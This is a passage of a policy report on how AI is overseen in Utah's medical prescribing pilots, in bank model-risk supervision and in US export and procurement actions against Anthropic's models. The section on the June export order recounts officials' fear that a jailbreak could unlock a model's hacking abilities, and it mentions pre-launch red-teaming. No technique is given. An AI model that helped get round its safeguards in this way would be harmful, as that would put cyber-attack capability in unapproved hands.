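Utah has admitted such systems one at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for a limited period by signing a "regulatory mitigation agreement", if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. Each agreement covers one named company, one described product and one set of tasks, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term is at most 12 months, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agreement doesn't affect federal law, so a product that the FDA considers a device still needs FDA authorisation.

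In October 2026, Utah approved Nolla Health's AI to write new prescriptions for acne. The AI can treat only mild cases, with creams and other topical medicines from an approved list. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review loosens in three stages. An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, has the same structure.

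| Stage | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals), as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician checks each one afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A physician checks a sample | Every week | 5–10% of renewals every month |

Only the first stage is a review requirement. In the second, the physician may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the wrong medicine. In the third, the state relies mainly on its choice of company, its limits on what the AI may prescribe, and the results of the earlier stages. The pilots therefore use review to evaluate the product, and the results to justify dropping the review requirement.

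If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be low enough for mild acne creams, but the drugs on Doctronic's list are more dangerous. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the list has 192 drugs, including blood thinners and insulin-stimulating diabetes medicines. If 250 patients were spread evenly across those drugs, regulators would see little more than one case for each.

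Utah has since fixed part of this problem. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions on its own before it can move to the second stage, and the Office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The rest of Doctronic's process is fairly careful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the steps. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and sends unclear cases to a physician. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A pharmacist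 who doubts a renewal can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agreement is weaker on evaluation. In support of its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its chief executive, in which its AI and clinicians reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The study concerns diagnosing new complaints, whereas the pilot concerns renewing existing prescriptions. The company's proposal lists the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and no established one exists. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in Tanner's article that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis.

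The agreement doesn't require the pilot to return to full review when the software changes. Under the proposal, the AI will be updated regularly and patients' outcomes will be used in its training. Physicians could therefore check 250 prescriptions from one version, and a quite different version could then work without that check. An FDA change control plan would at least require the company to say in advance how it would test the new version.

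Every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name. But during the pilot, the state has agreed not to enforce its professional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided she doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

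### The board's objection and the early results

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A patient whose blood pressure has been stable for ten years may only need more pills, but another patient's latest blood test may mean that the same pills are now harming her kidneys. Doctronic's software asks whether patients have had the right tests, and the dispute is partly about whether that can adequately replace a doctor's judgement.

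The state continued the pilot and now consults a working group of the board about new proposals. It has also decided to have outside evaluators examine them, as Stevens (2026) reported along with the October approvals in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

About three months after Doctronic's launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic itself rated the risk as minor or, at most, moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

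These results are for the AI and its reviewers working together. A clinician still authorised every request, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of what would happen without that authorisation. In November 2026, Tanner reported that the pilot was still in this first phase.

According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious. That is encouraging, but the slides don't give the agreement rate or specify whether the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, which would tend to increase agreement. Agreement is also less informative than disagreement, because it can include cases where the AI and a clinician both overlook the same drug interaction.

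### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 the Office published a draft of a general law for the state's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system can draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must decide on any action. A directive system can act before a provider has looked at the case if it follows a written protocol approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose or treat patients without meaningful review. Hospitals could use the last two classes only under an agreement like Doctronic's.

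The draft defines meaningful review more precisely than AB 3030 does. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must be able to change or reject it. Five things don't count:

- checking only a sample
- checking after the patient has received the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
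- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this definition, the second and third stages of Utah's own pilots involve no meaningful review. Consistent with this, the draft would keep systems at those stages inside the supervised programme.

It would also shift much of the physician's legal risk to the developer when a system operates without physician review. If a clinician relies on a wrong output, the law would presume that she met the standard of care unless something should reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before any clinician has reviewed its output, whoever controls it, including the developer and possibly a hospital that configures it, would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. The patient could recover the full amount from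 any one of them.

Liability also affects how reviewers behave. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarises, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% if an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% if participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to go along with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong, unless the court will hear how often the AI is wrong. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first takes longer, but it makes her judgement more independent and easier to defend.

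Some proposals would license the AI's operator instead. A bill in the Iowa Legislature would create a licence for companies that run certain clinical AI services. Utah's slides outline a possible version modelled on a doctor's career, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police its conduct. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who told the Associated Press that he thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state denies this on the grounds that its agreements are temporary and give a company no right to continue.

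A doctor's skills change slowly after her exams, but a company can replace an AI model overnight. A permanent licence for an AI would therefore have to specify which changes require it to repeat its residency.

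## Banking, lending and investment

Bank supervisors faced the problem of changing software long before hospitals did. American supervisors expect a bank to test every significant model it uses, keep testing it, and answer for its results even if another company built the model. They do not license each product.

### Testing a bank's models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this approach in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

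The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count. A program that estimates how likely applicants for car loans are to default does, and a bank that follows the guidance would handle it in four steps:

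1. It lists the model in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks.
2. It validates the model, usually before first use. Experts examine the design, assumptions and data, and review how the model performed in tests. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed.
3. It monitors whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.
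4. It compares the model's estimates with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis.

Suppose the model predicts that 2% of the bank's 1,000 self-employed borrowers will default, and 6% do. Outcomes analysis would show 60 defaults where the bank expected 20. That is far too many to be chance, so the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. A loan officer who read the same 1,000 applications one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them, since 94% of the borrowers repaid.

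Like a review requirement, the guidance describes a process, applies regardless of which company supplied the model, and sets no maximum error rate. But the process it describes is mostly model evaluation, whereas a bank could comply for years with a rule that required only review without anyone learning how often the model was wrong.

A bank has the same responsibility for a model it buys from a vendor, though the model is harder to validate. The vendor may keep its code and training data secret, so the bank has to rely more on comparing the model's estimates with actual results. The bank can also hire outsiders to validate the model.

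The weakness of SR 26-2 is that banks don't have to follow it. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators are also leaving the newest models untested to some extent, which strengthens the senator's case.

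### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has detailed guidance on testing a simple statistical formula that estimates defaults, but has to work out for itself how to test the summaries of applicants' finances that a language model writes for its loan officers.

State officials objected to gaps of this kind. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI.

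In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a crude program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

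The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence distinguishes approving an output before it takes effect from monitoring with the power to intervene, and matches each control to different risks. It also covers testing. The framework creates no requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC says it used AI to prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the result, but it doesn't describe what the human checked.

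### Brokers and their chatbots

Brokerage firms are bound by Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government oversight. The rule requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep it within the law. Generative AI doesn't change this requirement, as ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* explains. The system must also cover everything the firm outsources, according to McGuireWoods (2025), so a broker can't answer a complaint by blaming the company that built its chatbot.

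Another FINRA rule does require review. A qualified supervisor must generally approve advertising and other written material before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. This would cover a newsletter about bond funds drafted by a language model, but if the model writes the same paragraph in a reply to one client, the firm can usually just check a sample of such messages. That is a sensible way to limit reviewers' workload, but a chatbot that repeats one mistake in thousands of separate replies can do as much damage as a newsletter with the same mistake.

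FINRA's 2026 report also covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Dewan's *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* lists false output among the risks FINRA identifies. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that firms train staff and give them approved AI tools to keep them from using unsupervised ones. Rule 3110 doesn't prescribe a test for any of these tools, but a firm that had never tested its chatbot would struggle to show that it had a reasonable system for supervising the chatbot.

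### When a credit score is the decision

GDPR Article 22 covers solely automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), made it much harder for a European bank to avoid the article by having an employee sign every loan refusal.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

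The German court that heard OQ's case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind it to her. The lender would have to but couldn't, because SCHUFA hadn't told the lender how the score worked either.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court based this observation on the German court's description of how lenders behaved.

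An employee's signature therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 if she nearly always follows the score. The judgment also places legal duties on the company that produces the score, even though it never meets the borrower. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Article 22's exceptions still apply. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

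"Draws strongly" is hard to measure. If loan officers refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may have read each file carefully and found good reasons for nearly every refusal. A bank could find out by having officers judge some files before they see the score. Even then, Article 22 would address only whether the officers were making the decisions, not whether the score was accurate.

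### Supervising the suppliers

Bank supervisors have also begun to consider who supplies the technology. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These inquiries do not prohibit banks from using either. In September the federal agencies proposed new guidance on how banks should manage their suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period.

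The EU and the UK supervise some suppliers directly. Their main worry is that a failure at one supplier could disrupt many financial firms at once, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. The Bank of England's financial stability committee had concluded by 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could increase this risk, according to HM Treasury (2024).

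The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). On 18 November 2025, the three European financial authorities published a list of critical providers, which they chose partly by studying registers of financial firms' technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the method. The UK Treasury's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

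| | EU critical providers | UK critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | How much a large failure would disrupt finance; how important the dependent firms are; whether they rely on the provider for critical functions; how hard it is to replace | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system |
| Companies listed | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, plus data centre, telecoms and financial technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
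| Main duties | Annual risk analyses, reports to supervisors, on-site inspections | Arrangements to identify, manage and recover from disruption |
| Last resort | National authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service | Regulators can restrict or forbid the provider's services to financial firms |

Neither list names a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop models, but the authorities designated their cloud businesses. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore depends on a designated company to run the model, but it also depends on Anthropic, which is not designated, for how the model behaves. A parliamentary committee recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third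 party designations* (2026).

Companies don't need designation to sell to banks, and most suppliers will never have it. Nor does designation mean that regulators have approved a provider. But DORA comes close to restricting providers in one respect, because financial firms can't keep using a critical provider from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation.

Banks stay responsible for their own suppliers after European supervisors designate those suppliers as critical, as PayTechLaw points out in *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Banks would be unwise to treat the designation as a test of whether a supplier's models are accurate. A supplier could have excellent backups, recover quickly from a cyberattack and still sell a model that badly underestimates defaults.

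### Regulating activities or entities

Financial regulators have long argued over whether to write rules for activities or for the firms that perform them. Ball and Ramakrishnan drew on banking supervision for their proposal to regulate large AI developers, but the financial debate uses the terms somewhat differently.

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule, such as a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, constrains one activity on its own. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. Capital requirements are the standard example, because they limit a bank's lending in relation to how it funds itself. Every rule binds some firm, so knowing which firm must comply isn't enough to tell which kind of rule it is. By this definition,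 a maximum error rate for credit models would be activity-based even if it bound the model's developer.

Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules when an activity's own failure could cause a crisis and regulators can constrain it effectively without looking at the rest of the firm. They prefer entity-based rules when the danger comes from a firm's combination of activities. For example, a bank that funds long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time may collapse even if each loan is sound.

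Rules based on the type of firm and rules based on the activity both leave gaps. In an illustration by the IMF (2014), rules for one type of firm don't cover an activity once it moves to another type of firm, and rules for one activity don't cover firms that switch to a different, unregulated activity.

Restoy (2021), in *Fintech regulation*, sees a strong case for more entity-based rules, including rules on competition and operational resilience for large technology companies. Some people want to replace entity-based rules with "same activity, same regulation" so that technology companies and banks compete on equal terms, but he thinks there is little room to do this without sacrificing more important goals. If one company provides payments, loans and the cloud service that banks run on, a rule about payments alone would leave out much of the harm the company's failure could cause.

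Borio and colleagues reach a similar view of large technology companies, but they question whether activity-based rules must treat everyone equally. If the aim is to protect the whole financial system, a regulator can apply stricter payment standards to a company that handles more of the country's payments. The same reasoning could apply to a credit model that many banks use.

### Fifty banks with one model

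Suppose 50 banks buy the same car-loan model, which predicts that 2% of self-employed borrowers will default when 6% actually will. Each bank lends to 1,000 of these borrowers, and a trained loan officer reads every application properly. Together the banks expect 1,000 defaults but get 3,000.

Sharing a model can make simultaneous failures more likely without making a flaw more likely at any given bank. Suppose each model has a 4% chance of a flaw this serious. If the 50 banks used independently built models, an average of two would have the flaw, and the chance of ten or more having it would be below one in 10,000. If they share one model, the average is still two, but there is a 4% chance that all 50 lend too freely at once.

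Shared mistakes can also hurt applicants. If each bank's model wrongly refused 10% of good borrowers, and the models erred independently, only one good borrower in 1,000 would be wrongly refused by three banks in a row. If the banks shared a model, the figure could be one in ten, because each bank would give the same answer.

Careful review of individual loans would not reliably solve either problem. It could catch a flaw that shows up in a single file, such as a monthly income treated as an annual one. But a loan officer can't tell from one application that the model is wrong about self-employed borrowers in general.

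The SCHUFA judgment might help applicants find out why the model wrongly rejected them. It would do much less to reduce the excess lending, because few borrowers ask why they were approved.

Model risk management works better, because outcomes analysis at any one of the banks should reveal the excess defaults. But borrowers may take a year or two to default, and all 50 banks would keep lending in the meantime. Testing before first use could catch the flaw earlier. If each bank's experts had an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one team almost certainly would. But the teams would probably read the same vendor documents and run similar tests, so they might all miss it. A bank that found the flaw would have no duty under SR 26-2 to tell the other 49. Under the guidance, a bank should consider how its own models could fail together, but this doesn't cover its competitors' models.

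DORA's registers could at least show supervisors that the 50 banks share a supplier. Designating that supplier would make an outage less likely but would do little about the bad predictions.

In Borio and colleagues' terms, the problem starts with an activity, assessing credit, so an activity-based rule is a natural first response. It could require independent testing of any credit model and make the testing stricter as more banks rely on the model. Regulators would still need capital requirements to help each bank absorb its losses if the testing failed.

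A supervisor or independent laboratory could also find flaws that no bank could find alone. Suppose the model underestimates defaults only among self-employed taxi drivers, and each bank lends to 20 of them. Each bank would expect no defaults or one and would probably see one or two, which is too small a difference to reveal the flaw. Across all 50 banks, 60 of the 1,000 drivers would default instead of the expected 20, and the flaw would be obvious.

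Under central testing, banks may do less checking themselves once an official laboratory has passed the model. If the laboratory later found a serious flaw, 50 banks would need a replacement at the same time. Many might switch to the same second model unless they had prepared different replacements in advance.

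## Export controls, government purchasing and release approval

Once a rival army has the weights of a powerful AI model, it can copy them and run them on its own computers for as long as it likes. A government can't then withdraw the model the way a bank can stop using a credit model that has a serious flaw. Requiring people to review the outputs wouldn't help either, because the reviewers would work for the army.

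National-security rules usually depend on who receives a technology or who supplies it. Export controls mainly restrict recipients. A government can also restrict a provider by refusing to buy from it if it fears spying or sabotage. In 2026 the United States used both powers against Anthropic, an American company.

### Controlling who receives a technology

The US Commerce Department has kept an Entity List of foreign companies, universities and other organisations since 1997. Anyone who wants to send them goods or technology covered by US export rules generally needs a licence, which officials refuse by default for many of the listed organisations. A committee from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote.

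In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, to the list. American chipmakers then needed a licence to supply Zhipu, but an American hospital could still use Zhipu's model to write its letters. The list restricts what a company can get from the United States, not what it can sell, so it isn't a list of unsafe AI providers, though cautious buyers may treat it as one.

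Shortly before leaving office that month, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open model. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

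That control restricted models based on the computation used to train them. It covered the transfer of weights, so a foreign customer could still have queried an American model over the internet. US export law can reach much further, because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the concept became important in June 2026.

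### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

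The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get it early, so that companies running power grids or hospitals can fix their software before attackers have the same tool. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

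The order covers a model based on how it performs in an evaluation, regardless of who developed it or how much computation was used to train it. But the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking and good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

Opponents had feared that a voluntary process would become a licensing requirement. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from technology leaders. Twelve days later the president signed a version of the order that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory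 system would need.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 assessments under public agreements with developers. According to Tillipman, the order gave the NSA the decisive judgement. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its assessments.

### The June order against Anthropic

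Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and it went to a smaller group.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

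If the hospital's letter-writing software had relied on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening, even if a clinician read every letter. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools for hidden connections to the two models and warned that switching to another model might require separate checks.

The letter gave no details of the danger, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke to journalists. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an Axios report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Officials believed that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within weeks. *Trump admin says Anthropic's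 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability.

Anthropic, by contrast, understood that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked its cyber abilities in general. The company conceded that somebody probably would one day.

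The two sides disagree about how much more a jailbroken Fable helps attackers than the tools they already have. Tests could settle this, but neither side has published any. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the officials were anonymous. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good reply to the jailbreak in the demonstration, but it doesn't show what a better jailbreak would unlock in Fable, which had Mythos's underlying abilities.

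### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. In a letter quoted in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Fable returned with tighter safeguards that send more requests to weaker models.

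The restriction on two models ended with the provider making commitments, some of them about models that don't exist yet. None of the commitments Reuters quoted sets a level of jailbreak resistance. An outsider can't tell whether officials lifted the controls because Fable had become safer, because the government's own systems had become safer, or because relations with the company had improved.

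OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, this let the administration screen the model's users. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to the government "picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

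### Licensing in practice

In a narrow sense, the United States did require licences for AI models in June. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable and Mythos, so for 18 days it had needed one. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI had agreed to a request.

Many commentators think the two episodes amount to a general system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches much the same conclusion, though the two think tanks rarely agree about regulation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that the big question after 12 June was whether the government had singled out Anthropic,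 and concludes from the delay of GPT-5.6 that it had not.

Just Security, a national-security law journal, had argued that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. That may be legally correct, but a court can only block a policy that somebody challenges. A company with a finished model loses customers every day it waits for a judge, and both restrictions ended in less time than most lawsuits take to reach a hearing.

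The government's treatment of the two companies' best models in June can fairly be called "licensing" as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* defines it. Whether the term describes the whole industry is less certain, because two cases don't show what would happen to a third developer that ignored a request.

Developers would probably find a formal licence easier to deal with than an informal system. A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a retinal scanner knows roughly what evidence it must supply. In June nobody, including the administration, knew what a frontier model had to achieve, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the informal system may be worse because it has no public standard and no appeal.

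Tillipman shows how the voluntary framework could become compulsory without any order like the one of 12 June. A federal agency could give bidders extra credit for putting their models through the process, and later refuse bids from those that hadn't. Large contractors would then demand the same of their software suppliers, including some that never deal with the government directly. The federal security programme for cloud computing developed in this way, beginning as guidance, then becoming a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and eventually entering statute.

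### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the administration to publish it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had seen the rules but most open-source developers hadn't.

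A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office still declined to hand over key documents in early November. Several bills in Congress would put release rules into law, but for now a small developer can't find out what the government expects.

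The government has a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. If it published its test questions and attack methods, developers could train their models to do well on them, and criminals could learn from them. Tillipman accepts this, but would publish the general method and what a designation means, and keep only the threat details in a classified annex. Banks and drug companies already work under rules of this kind, with public standards and confidential examiners' files.

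### Chinese AI on government devices

Governments can restrict a provider more simply by refusing to use its products. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and Taiwan and several South Korean ministries also imposed restrictions. Texas has since extended its ban to other Chinese technology companies that develop AI, including Alibaba.

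Officials worried mainly about data. DeepSeek's app stores users' prompts on servers in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If a civil servant pasted a confidential memo into the chatbot, human review of the reply would not undo the disclosure.

These bans are narrow. A Texas official can still use DeepSeek on her own phone, and a private hospital in Texas can use it to write letters. The worry about data doesn't apply when an agency runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, though the risk of hidden bias or sabotage remains.

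### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That day the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even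 unrelated business. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that send disputes to different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal technology purchases |
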